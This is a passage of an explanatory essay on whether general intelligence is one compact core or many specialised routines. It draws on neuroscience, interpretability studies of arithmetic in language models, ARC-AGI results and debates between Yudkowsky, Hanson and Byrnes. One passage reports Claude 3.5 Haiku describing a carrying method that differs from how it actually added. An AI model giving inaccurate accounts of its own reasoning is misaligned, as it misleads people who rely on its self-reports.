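The mixed task combines the judgement from the colour task with the eye movements from the shape task. The researchers trained a computer program to tell whether a monkey was looking at red or green from the activity of neurons in its prefrontal cortex during the colour task. The program also worked during the mixed task, although the monkeys had to look towards different corners than in the colour task. Another program, trained to recognise eye movements in the shape task, worked in the mixed task too. During the mixed task, the shared colour signal appeared about 60 milliseconds before the shared movement signal, as if the brain were running one part and then the other.

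The monkeys had trained on these tasks for months, and the researchers did not test whether shared parts help them learn a new task. The monkeys were slow to work out which task they were doing, since nobody told them when it changed. In the mixed task, they got 62% right on the 15th trial after a change and 77% on the 75th. The study shows that a brain can reuse the same parts in several tasks, but not that it can combine them on demand.

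In a 2011 study, Cole and colleagues trained a program to recognise individual rules, such as judging sweetness, from brain scans of people doing practised tasks. The program could then recognise the same rules from activity in the prefrontal cortex when people followed combinations of rules that were new to them.

### Does a programmer need to understand the problem?

Armstrong suspected that writing programs already takes general understanding, but it does not always. Natural selection produced the male mouse's timer without any understanding. That took a great many generations, though, while people can write a routine in minutes. The real difficulty is therefore explaining how a person finds a good routine so quickly.

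The evidence suggests several shortcuts to writing a new mental routine. An instruction lets the learner use someone else's understanding. A library of parts makes the new program shorter, just as having the word "sweet" means people don't need to work out a definition of sweetness. An editing operation supplies a little understanding, such as the fact that a list can often be handled one item at a time. If little enough is left to work out, trial and error can then do the rest.

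None of these is a general understanding of problems, so a programmer could be built from simple parts. But this gives some support to the collection view, because the editing operations are themselves a collection of tricks that suit some problems and not others. Rule and colleagues' model was weak on repetition because it lacked the right tricks. People may have many more tricks, or a few that are much more general.

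Armstrong's doubt is still strong for problems that come without a test of success. In the list experiment, people saw the right answer after every guess, and every task in Chollet's scheme includes a way of scoring responses. Someone who wants to make a new colleague feel welcome has no such score and must decide what would count as success and which facts matter. Skill at writing routines doesn't settle those questions. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined an intelligence that is excellent at making specialists but terrible at deciding which ones to make.

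### One faculty or several?

Brain injuries suggest that learning a new mental routine depends on several systems. Frontal damage can cause goal neglect, in which people remember an instruction but don't follow it. By contrast, H.M. could form almost no lasting memories of facts or events after an operation removed most of the hippocampus on both sides. He could still follow an instruction to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and over three days he became good at it, although each day he had forgotten ever having tried.

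A person can lose the ability to act on an instruction but still remember it, or forget the instruction but keep the skill learned from it. *Strategic Cognitive Sequencing* likewise distinguishes instructed learning, which is fast and needs little or no practice, from reward learning, which is slow and depends on a different brain system. "Programmer faculty" is probably best understood as a name for what these systems do together. That makes it less like a single general mechanism, though most of the systems seem to work in any domain.

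They also have limits that apply in every domain. *A role for proactive control in rapid instructed task learning* argues that to follow a new instruction, people must form new links between things they already know and keep those links active. Working memory can hold only a few links at once, so people fail at a long set of instructions that they could learn by practising a few steps at a time. Habits help because steps merged into one rule no longer take up that space.

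Sotala's suggestion that new skills must fit the brain's existing equipment also has some support. Chollet cites experiments in which people had to connect points on a map. With few points, they quickly found a route close to the shortest, probably because they could see it. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a simple rule that keeps choosing the farthest remaining point. They understood the new goal, but without help from vision they came up with poor routines.

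Anyone who heard the farthest-point rule from somebody else could follow it at once and do better. Writing also makes up for a small working memory, as it did for the schoolchildren in Delhi. Most of a person's mental routines come at least partly from other people, so the range of things humans can do overstates what any one person's programmer faculty could achieve. Turing made this point in the report that described the unorganised machine. He thought people spend their first twenty years absorbing techniques from others and then perhaps add a very few discoveries of their own, so the human community as a whole carries out the search for new techniques.

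## Do AI models use general procedures or many separate rules?

A language model also learns most of its techniques from people, by predicting text that they wrote. Its developers don't decide whether it learns one procedure for all addition problems or many rules that each cover some of them. But researchers can investigate this more precisely in a model than in a brain, because they can record the activity of every part, change any of it and run the same problem again.

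### Tracing a subtraction

Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta, can complete "226 − 68 =" without writing down any steps. Each of its 32 layers contains attention heads and artificial neurons. Attention heads copy information from one place in the text to another. Neurons become active when their input matches a pattern, and then make some answers more likely.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of the model do the subtraction. They first ran the model on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved each part's activity. Then they ran "226 − 68 =" but replaced one part's activity with its saved activity. If this made 158 less likely or 38 more likely, that part had helped to produce the answer. They repeated this for every part and many problems.

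A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign, where neurons in the second half of the network computed the answer. To check that they had found the parts that mattered, the researchers fixed all the others at their average activity, which removed any information about the particular problem. The remaining circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer. Only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were necessary.

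Nikankin and colleagues then plotted when each of these neurons became active. One responded to subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180. Others responded when a number was even, or when the result left a certain remainder after division. Of the top neurons, 91% fitted at least one simple rule of this kind.

Loose rules can give an exact answer if there are enough of them. Suppose that four neurons each add a point to every number that fits their rule:

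- The result is between 150 and 180.
- The result is between 140 and 165.
- The result is even.
- The result leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

Only 158 gets all four points. Its closest rivals, such as 148 and 168, get three.

If the model works like this, removing one kind of rule should mainly affect the problems that rule covers. When rules were removed this way, accuracy on those problems fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. Other rules still favoured the right answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model has a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or a memorised table of answers.

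This looks like the collection view applied within a single skill, which is made up of many separate rules. But the researchers chose the types of rule after looking at the neurons, and counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap was above 60%. A neuron that responds to remainders might also be part of a more orderly method.

### Adding by turning a dial

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports signs of a general method for addition in three models, including a close relative of Llama3-8B. The models represent a number as a position on each of several dials. On a dial with ten positions, 36 and 46 share a position because they have the same last digit. Other dials have 2, 5 and 100 positions. The models also represent the number's size along a straight line.

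To add two numbers, a model can turn each dial by both amounts. For 36 + 59, the ten-position dial turns by 0.6 and then 0.9 of a circle. That makes one and a half turns, which leaves it at 5. The hundred-position dial turns by 0.36 and 0.59 and ends up at 95. If the model can read the large dial only roughly, the small one still fixes the last digit. In mathematical terms, a dial with $T$ positions stores the cosine and sine of $2\pi a/T$ for each number $a$, and a standard identity gives the position of the sum:

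$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}=\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\cos\frac{2\pi b}{T}-\sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\sin\frac{2\pi b}{T}.$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing the model's activity for a number with the activity their formula predicted. The model then favoured the right answer almost as strongly as it did with the real activity. Removing the dials and the line impaired addition about as much as removing everything the model had stored about the number.

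But they could not find the step that combines the two turns, and they accept that the dials may be one of several methods. A formula's good fit to the data is also weak evidence that a model uses that particular method. Small networks trained to add sometimes learn a variant of the dial method called the pizza algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that when researchers generated artificial data from both methods, each method's formula explained 81% of the variation in the other's data.

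Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from what people write, but had developed its own way of doing it.

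The path for the last digit includes a component that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Anthropic's researchers found the same component active in text that contained no sums. For example, it helped the model predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Each volume's year is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced the component with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. A rule for one narrow calculation can therefore apply in many contexts. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

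### Six months after August

The rule and dial explanations now seem more compatible. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. A dial with twelve positions would suit this problem, and the model does represent the months in a circle. However, it finds the answer by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, without using the circle.

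The researchers showed this by moving the intermediate result from one problem to another. When they moved it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved it from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. When the model got a month wrong, it had often added correctly and failed only at converting the sum to a month.

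In one layer, 28 neurons did most of the layer's computation for addition and for problems about months, weekdays and hours. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%.

Each of the 28 neurons looks like one of Nikankin's rules. For example, one responds when two even numbers make an even sum. But the neurons form groups, and each group computes the position of the sum on one dial. The same network can therefore be accurately described as a collection of rules at the level of single neurons and as a fairly regular procedure at the level of groups.

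The procedure is only partly general. The model uses it for four kinds of problem but still has to turn 14 into February, and Feucht and colleagues did not work out how it does that. They also studied only one model and one type of question. The result fits a collection of mechanisms that share parts, which Carruthers allows in his version of massive modularity.

### Right in code, wrong in symbols

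Models can solve a problem in one form and fail at it in another, which is puzzling if the parts are shared. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026), the smallest model tested got 73% of multiplications right when they were written as Python code, 48% as word problems and 21% in plain symbols. Similarly, the young sellers in Kolkata and Delhi did sums well at the market but poorly on paper.

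Naganna and colleagues found that many of the same neurons were important in all three formats. When a larger model solved a problem in another format but not in symbols, they copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

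They conclude that the model fails because it puts the shared circuit into the wrong state, not because it has a separate circuit for each format. The experiment is good evidence that the formats share a circuit, but weaker evidence about where the failure starts. These neurons help produce the answer, so copying their activity may carry over the right answer even if the fault lies earlier, which it could, in how the model reads the problem.

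Longer sums show a regular procedure with a characteristic weakness. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had the model Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. A model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to know what to carry before it has written the digits to the right. Wen and colleagues found that it estimates the carry on a continuous scale. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the amount flowing into the hundreds is

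$$\frac{14}{10}+\frac{11}{100}=1.51.$$

The model should carry the whole-number part, 1. A small error does not change the carried digit here, but if the true amount is 0.99, a slight overestimate makes the model carry 1 instead of 0 and write a digit that is one too high. Errors did cluster around such thresholds. A model that used a table of memorised answers or the exact method children learn at school would not be expected to show this pattern.

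These studies mostly concern small models that answer immediately. Newer models can write out the steps or use a calculator, and when they do, their accuracy depends much less on such circuits.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Arithmetic is a favourable case for finding a regular procedure, because researchers know what to look for and models have seen a huge number of sums. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would discover a general law it had not been told in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

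One law generated all these orbits. The force between a planet and its sun is proportional to both masses and falls with the square of the distance:

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}.$$

To see whether the model had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on forces, reasoning that a model that already represents masses and distances should need few examples. The model learned poorly. The researchers then used a program that searches for formulas to summarise the model's predictions in five samples of solar systems. The program found a different formula for each sample, none of them Newton's. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which leaves out distance. The program found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

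Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had separate rules for separate tasks. They found something similar in models trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. These models usually chose legal moves, but one kind often got pieces wrong when further trained to reconstruct the board. Its incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones, so the model had learned little beyond what its original task required.

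The five formulas may not reflect any law of force in the model. A program that searches for a formula will return one even if the predictions it is given are just inaccurate. The model also didn't need a law of force to predict orbits. Johannes Kepler predicted them from their elliptical shape decades before Newton explained them, and his method works for any planet that orbits a single sun.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word. The model therefore started training with no information about which intervals were close together. It never learned an accurate map, so it could hardly find a law that depends on distance.

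Liu and colleagues gave a similar network ordinary coordinates and added noise during training so that it learned to cope with small errors. This network fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal quantities that matched Newton's forces. A network with a long record of the orbit can easily predict the next position by continuing the curve, but one with only the last few positions has to calculate the planet's acceleration.

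So whether a network learns a general law can depend on its inductive bias, as we would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems. Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits than Vafa and colleagues, and they knew which law they hoped to find. Their restriction gave the network a useful hint, though one much less specific than the law itself.

### Does training in one domain improve others?

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but this is weak evidence that training in one domain improves performance in others, because developers train each new model in many domains at once. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) looked at more than 20 models that were good at mathematics. Some had also improved at other tasks, such as coding, answering science questions and following instructions, but others had not.

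These models differed in many ways, so the researchers also trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Some copies learned to imitate worked solutions. Others learned by reinforcement, in which they tried the problems themselves and training strengthened whatever led to right answers. The copies trained by reinforcement generally improved in other domains too, while those that imitated solutions often got worse outside mathematics. Imitation also changed the model's internal activity more. A likely reason is that imitation trains a model to write like someone else, word by word, whereas reinforcement strengthens solutions the model already produces.

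Reinforcement may teach a general skill or bring out one the model already had. In another 2025 study, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen model on mathematics but gave out the rewards at random. Its score on a standard set of problems still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from methods the model already had. Random rewards did not help some other families of models.

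Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues found a related pattern in the same year when they trained models with reinforcement learning in six domains. The models improved readily at mathematics, coding and science when trained in other domains, but they needed direct training to improve at logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables. Mathematics, coding and science are much more common in the text models learn from, so the models probably already had more skill in them for reinforcement learning to bring out.

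Transfer of this kind doesn't require a single mechanism that gets stronger with exercise. A model that learns to check its work, or to try another approach when stuck, will do better wherever it already has suitable skills. The reading programme that raised American children's mathematics scores may have worked similarly, by improving something both subjects require.

### Puzzles and games without instructions

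A model could do all of this with routines from its training. To test whether AI systems can form new ones, Chollet published a set of puzzles called ARC alongside his 2019 measure of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the grids contain green outlines, and the rule is to fill the closed ones with yellow but not the ones with gaps. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the rules use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so knowing a lot of facts is little help.

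The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed, so a model can lose points for wasted moves even in a game it wins. The games partly answer the objection that solvers of such tests are always told what counts as success, although each game's designer still chose the goal.

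When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, the leading models scored much higher. The table combines figures from the foundation and two reviews by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

| Test | Model | Date | Score |
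|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | OpenAI's o3 | May 2025 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (games) | Leading models | March 2026 | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 100% |

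These results rule out the view that AI models can only repeat solutions they have seen. The best models can now learn the rules and aim of an unfamiliar game by playing it, with few wasted moves. It is less clear how far this ability extends, because developers can train a model on the published games and many similar ones. That practice would count against the model on Chollet's measure.

The setup, which is the software that connects a model to the game, determines what the model sees at each turn, what record it keeps of earlier moves and which tools it can use. Adapting the setup to OpenAI's models raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by almost 30 points, so some of its failures on the standard setup were not failures to understand the games. Having paper made a similar difference to the schoolchildren in Delhi. A model given only better memory still has to do the learning, but if the setup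 also supplies advice on how to play such games, some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote that advice. The comparison with Claude Fable 5.2 is fair only on the standard setup, where Fable did better.

Even a perfect score doesn't show how a model solves the tasks. It might have a single procedure for forming and testing guesses, a large stock of routines from similar games, or the ability to write a small program for each new one. In a 2024 experiment with the original ARC puzzles, Wen-Ding Li, Keya Hu and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on the same puzzles. One learned to write a program that explained the examples, and the other learned to produce the finished grid directly. They solved different puzzles. The program writer did better when a puzzle required exact calculation or several steps, and the other did better when the rule was easier to see than to state.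 Combining the two gave a higher score than either achieved alone, but someone who saw only that score couldn't tell that two methods had produced it.

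## Is there a simple core that explains general intelligence?

Two minds can handle the same range of problems for different reasons. One might have a single compact design that works for all the problems, while the other might have many parts that combine well. So people can agree that a mind is general and still disagree about whether its generality has a simple explanation. If there is a simple explanation, one discovery might make an AI system better at nearly everything.

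### Compact or composite

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* (2022), an essay on LessWrong, defines two hypotheses. The compact hypothesis is that some methods work well on most real-world problems and are not put together from narrower methods. They must also be efficient, which rules out random guessing. The ensemble hypothesis is that such methods don't exist or are hopelessly inefficient, and that a mind becomes general by choosing, building and combining narrow ones.

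The hypotheses have different implications for how a mind improves. If a mind makes all its predictions with one compact method, getting better at predicting the weather should also make it better at predicting elections. A mind that relies on an ensemble of methods would have to study elections too to get better at predicting them.

The essay concludes that people are ensembles. Part of its evidence is that six-month-old babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human faces, but by nine months they are better with human faces. It argues that a fully general system for recognising faces would not narrow in this way. This evidence is weak, because a general learner with limited capacity would also adapt to the faces it sees most.

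One reader objected that the essay had left out a mind that needs a special process for each kind of task but can make new ones as required. The author replied that this was what "ensemble" meant. The ensemble hypothesis therefore includes a programmer faculty, and gains can spread in more than two ways:

| What improves | What gets better |
|---|---|
| A single method used for everything | All tasks at once |
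| The process that makes specialised methods | New tasks, which the mind learns faster |
| One specialised method | Only the tasks that use it |

No real mind would fit the first row perfectly. A chess player who uses a general method of thinking must still learn which arrangements of pieces are dangerous, and that knowledge doesn't help at Go.

The essay also suggests that the more regularity the world has, the more compact the best methods will be. But a world with plenty of structure may still favour a mind with many parts. The same reader imagined a flat plain with a hundred tall spikes, where there is a lot to gain but a climber has to find each spike separately.

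### The Master Program and the tinker

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the question in *Much Ado About Not Very Much*, published in a 1988 issue of *Daedalus* about AI. He borrowed the biologist François Jacob's comparison of evolution to a tinker, who keeps trying spare parts in new places and sometimes finds one that works. If evolution programmed the brain this way, there may be no "Master Program", only billions of bits of tinkering. In that case, Putnam thought, AI might never get very far in simulating human intelligence.

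Putnam doubted that a single "Master Program" explains intelligence, because nobody had found one for induction, which is reasoning from past cases to new ones. Suppose that nobody who has entered Emerson Hall at Harvard has ever spoken Inuit, and that Ukuk, who speaks it, is about to enter. One pattern in past experience suggests that Ukuk will lose the language at the door. Another, that people keep their languages wherever they go, suggests that Ukuk will still speak it inside. Everyone trusts the second pattern, but it is hard to state a rule that selects it. The obvious rule is to trust the pattern with more evidence behind it. Putnam replied that as a child he had no idea how often either pattern had held, yet he would not have predicted that Ukuk would lose the language.

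Daniel Dennett answered in the same issue with *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, which recalled a 1978 debate. The linguist Noam Chomsky conceded there that thinking might depend on thousands of makeshift devices, but said psychology would then not be interesting. He thought it would be interesting only if it had a few deep laws, like physics, or no laws at all. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky replied that psychology could turn out to be like engineering, and Dennett agreed. He described "the mind as gadget", a middle ground between the mind as crystal and the mind as chaos, with elegant solutions in some places and makeshift ones in others.

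Dennett accused Putnam of treating the worst case, an astronomical number of unrelated fixes, as the only alternative to a Master Program. Putnam denied this in a note, writing that even if evolution had modified the mind astronomically often, the results could be partly organised in a hierarchy, and many principles might explain how they work together. Neither expected a single formula. They disagreed mainly about whether AI research had taught anyone anything about the mind.

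Putnam saw two ways to give a machine the background knowledge that induction needs. Researchers could enter it by hand, which would take generations, or they could build a machine that learned from people, as a child does. Dennett pointed out that Douglas Lenat's Cyc project was already trying the first, which was estimated to take one person centuries of work. Putnam preferred the second but knew of nobody with an interesting idea about how a learning strategy for all topics would work.

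Language models have since learned a vast amount of background knowledge from text, and they would handle Ukuk's case easily. Their success weakens Putnam's argument for pessimism, because even if intelligence does take billions of small adjustments, researchers don't have to write them if a much simpler procedure can learn them.

### Many parts that need one another

Yudkowsky believes that general intelligence exists and has answered Chollet's denial of it. But in an early paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he rejected the idea that general intelligence has a single essence. He blamed AI's past failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would explain everything. He described intelligence as a system of interdependent parts on five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

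In this account, evolution could not plan ahead, so each part had to be useful for some other reason before general intelligence existed. Our ancestors became more complex without becoming generally intelligent, until they had all the parts they needed. The last step could then be small even though the whole system is complicated.

Yudkowsky also warned that a method such as a neural network is not generally intelligent just because people can train it on almost any problem. The warning was reasonable, but language models have weakened it by becoming good at a very wide range of tasks, even though their designers built in nothing like his five levels. He could reply that training may have produced the interdependent parts inside the network.

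The LessWrong entry on general intelligence takes a similar position but stresses what different tasks have in common. A smith and a ship's captain both have to plan in stages and correct their movements as they go, though their work would seem quite different to an ancient Greek. A brain that got better at this planning and correction would improve at both jobs. The entry suggests that humans gained some set of new or better processes of this kind, along with bigger brains, but leaves open how many.

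### Hanson's toolbox

The economist Robin Hanson offers a different explanation, based on an analogy with single-celled organisms. A bacterium makes many more enzymes than it needs in any one environment. This uses extra resources, but the spare enzymes make it easier for evolution to produce new combinations that work. Hanson suggests that the brain likewise has an extra-large set of mental tools that can connect in many ways, and some simple means of searching for good connections. General intelligence would then come mostly from the number of tools. Hanson guesses that a simulated brain doing one job could manage without half or more of its modules.

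In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into the design of minds would matter most. A small team with those insights might build an AI that improved its own design and soon left every rival behind. Hanson thought that most of a mind's power lies in its content, meaning its stock of knowledge and specialised tools, which is why he approved of Cyc. He expected AI projects to advance more or less together, because nobody could discover all of that content at once and projects could copy or buy pieces of it from one another.

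Later events favour Hanson on some points. The leading AI systems came from large companies that use similar methods and enormous amounts of content, rather than from a small team with a secret method. But these systems learned their content through a general procedure, whereas Cyc's staff had to write its content by hand.

The argument resumed in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, given only the rules of Go, learned the game by playing against itself. It beat earlier versions that had also learned from human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple design can outdo centuries of accumulated knowledge. Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list, without coming close to human breadth. His reply was strong in 2017, because AlphaGo Zero could play only Go, but it is weaker now that one training method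 produces models that can write code, translate and prove theorems.

### A core still to be found?

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that people have a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He gives the example of running a restaurant. A developer might prepare a language model for the job by collecting files from many successful restaurants or building a simulated one for it to practise in. A person can just take the job and work out how to do it. Byrnes expects that a future AI with the core could do the same in any field.

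He thinks the core is in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, most with six or so layers of cells, and he regards it as more or less one learning procedure that starts with no knowledge. But the cortex is only approximately uniform. Yudkowsky cited a count of 52 anatomically distinct areas in each half, and areas that share a basic plan can still differ in important ways. After early strokes, language returns in the same mirror-image place on the other side of the brain, which suggests that some of these differences are inborn.

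Like Cannell, Byrnes points to the small size of the genome. But one reader estimated that the part that codes for the brain is about a megabyte. That is about as much text as a 330-page book, which would have room for dozens of inventions.

Another reader argued that the brain's method of learning probably combines many innovations, perhaps 20, each hard to discover. Evolution works by small changes, and each one usually has to be useful by itself. A third reader pointed out that the order matters. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. Researchers who copy the brain could face the same problem.

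Byrnes also argues that little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. The two lines split roughly six million years ago, or about 240,000 generations at 25 years each. In that time, evolution could not have built hundreds of complex new mechanisms from nothing, but it could have adjusted a lot. The two genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, and around half of those changes happened on the human side. If only one in a thousand of the human changes affected the brain, that would still be more than 17,000.

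A small change could also have had large effects by letting people learn from one another. Hanson thinks our ancestors' tools became good enough for them to copy each other reliably, and that culture produced the later gains. A 2007 study by Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues supports this. Two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but succeeded about twice as often on social tasks, such as copying a solution. The experimenters were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage.

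Culture also complicates the evidence that the LessWrong entry presents as the most convincing, that one species can both land probes on Mars and prove Fermat's Last Theorem. No individual could do either from scratch, and people with brains much like ours lived for about 200,000 years before anyone farmed. A simple core would explain why the same brain could later learn physics, but so would Hanson's toolbox if it included a good ability to copy others.

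Byrnes argues that general intelligence could have a simple core even though nobody has found it, because simple ideas can be very hard to discover. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had resisted mathematicians for more than 150 years when he wrote but might have an elegant proof. He also claims that language models get nearly all their power from imitating people and so are naturally limited to what people already know. Newer models also learn by attempting problems themselves, which weakens this claim, but Byrnes had predicted that such training would not take them to superintelligence either.

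Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that language models already have a simple core. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of it. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that brains and language models differ mainly in how they train. On this view, a brain is like an enormous network that learns in large steps from a small but varied set of experiences. If so, language models may already have a core similar to the brain's but use it differently.

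### A simple recipe and a mass of content

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, the writer Scott Alexander (2023) compares intelligence to strength, much as Chollet compared it to physical fitness. He was responding to a complaint that people who expect AI to become vastly more intelligent must believe in intelligence as an ideal essence, like a Platonic form. The word "strength" is useful because people who are good at lifting tend to be good at wrestling and gripping too. The grip strengths of a person's two hands correlate at 0.76, and scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72.

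This argument defends the word "intelligence" but doesn't support a simple core. Alexander's other argument is closer to the compact hypothesis. He writes that researchers tried for decades to build expert knowledge of language or vision into AI, while OpenAI succeeded with a "giant blob" of network, computing power and data. The computer scientist Richard Sutton called this the bitter lesson: general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human insight.

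Rogers (2026) distinguishes a strong reading of the bitter lesson, that scale is all anyone needs, from a weaker one, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten those relying on human knowledge. She also asks whose knowledge a language model uses. AlphaGo Zero generated its own games, but a language model learns from text that people wrote, so it relies on human knowledge even if no linguist helped design it.

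A learning method can be much smaller than what it learns. Around the start of 2023, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program that trains a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2. The program is about 600 lines long and takes up some 30 kilobytes, not counting the large libraries of general software it uses. The trained network takes up about 500 megabytes, more than 16,000 times as much, and the text it learns from takes up about 40 gigabytes. A network trained by such a short program can still be a collection of specialised parts, like the groups of neurons that do arithmetic in Llama.

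The compact hypothesis may therefore describe how a mind learns but not how it works once it has learned. In that case, Hanson and Alexander can both be largely right. Byrnes, though, thinks human learning is also much more efficient than AI's. A teenager can learn to drive in about 30 hours, far less practice than a self-driving car needs. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, suspects that AI has made little progress on this efficiency and has improved mostly through wider and better data.

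*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) objects that a teenager learning to drive has already had nearly two decades of general training. Someone who has walked, cycled and watched traffic knows most of what driving requires. An experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues in 2018 supports this. They took a simple video game with ladders, a key and spikes, and replaced the pictures with meaningless patterns while keeping the rules. People took much longer to finish the altered game, although a standard learning program did about equally well on both versions. Much of the players' speed on the original had come from what they already knew about ladders and keys. The experiment doesn't show how people learned so much about the world, or whether doing so takes a better method than today's AI has.

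### Why it matters for the speed of progress

A compact design would make research pay off in many fields at once. Suppose the first round of work on predicting house prices is worth $1,000 to a company, and each later round is worth half as much as the one before. No number of rounds would be worth more than $2,000 in total, so if each round costs $5,000, the company won't begin. But if the same work improved predictions in a hundred equally valuable fields, the first round would be worth $100,000, and each of the first five rounds would be worth more than it cost.

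The LessWrong essay argues that AI would improve much faster if general intelligence were compact. It acknowledges that returns need not shrink steadily. For example, a slightly better prediction can be very valuable in a contest where the winner takes most of the prize. Under the ensemble hypothesis, gains can also spread if researchers improve the process that creates new skills.

A simple core would not guarantee quick progress. Byrnes guesses that once a system with the core did anything impressive, it would take at most about 30 person-years of work to make it superintelligent. But Greenblatt expects early versions to be weak and to need far more computing power than later ones. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, had a simple learning method, but he estimates that it needed 30 to 300 times as much computation to far surpass the best human Go players as to match a skilled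 one.

A mind made up of separate skills could still improve quickly. One reader of the essay asked why an AI that can run many copies of itself could not learn every field in parallel. Alexander makes a related point by comparing intelligence to strength. If a box of steroids had a lid so tight that only a strong person could open it, anyone strong enough to open it could become stronger still, even though strength is only a bundle of separate abilities. Likewise, an AI that was good at designing computer chips could speed up its own progress without having a simple core.
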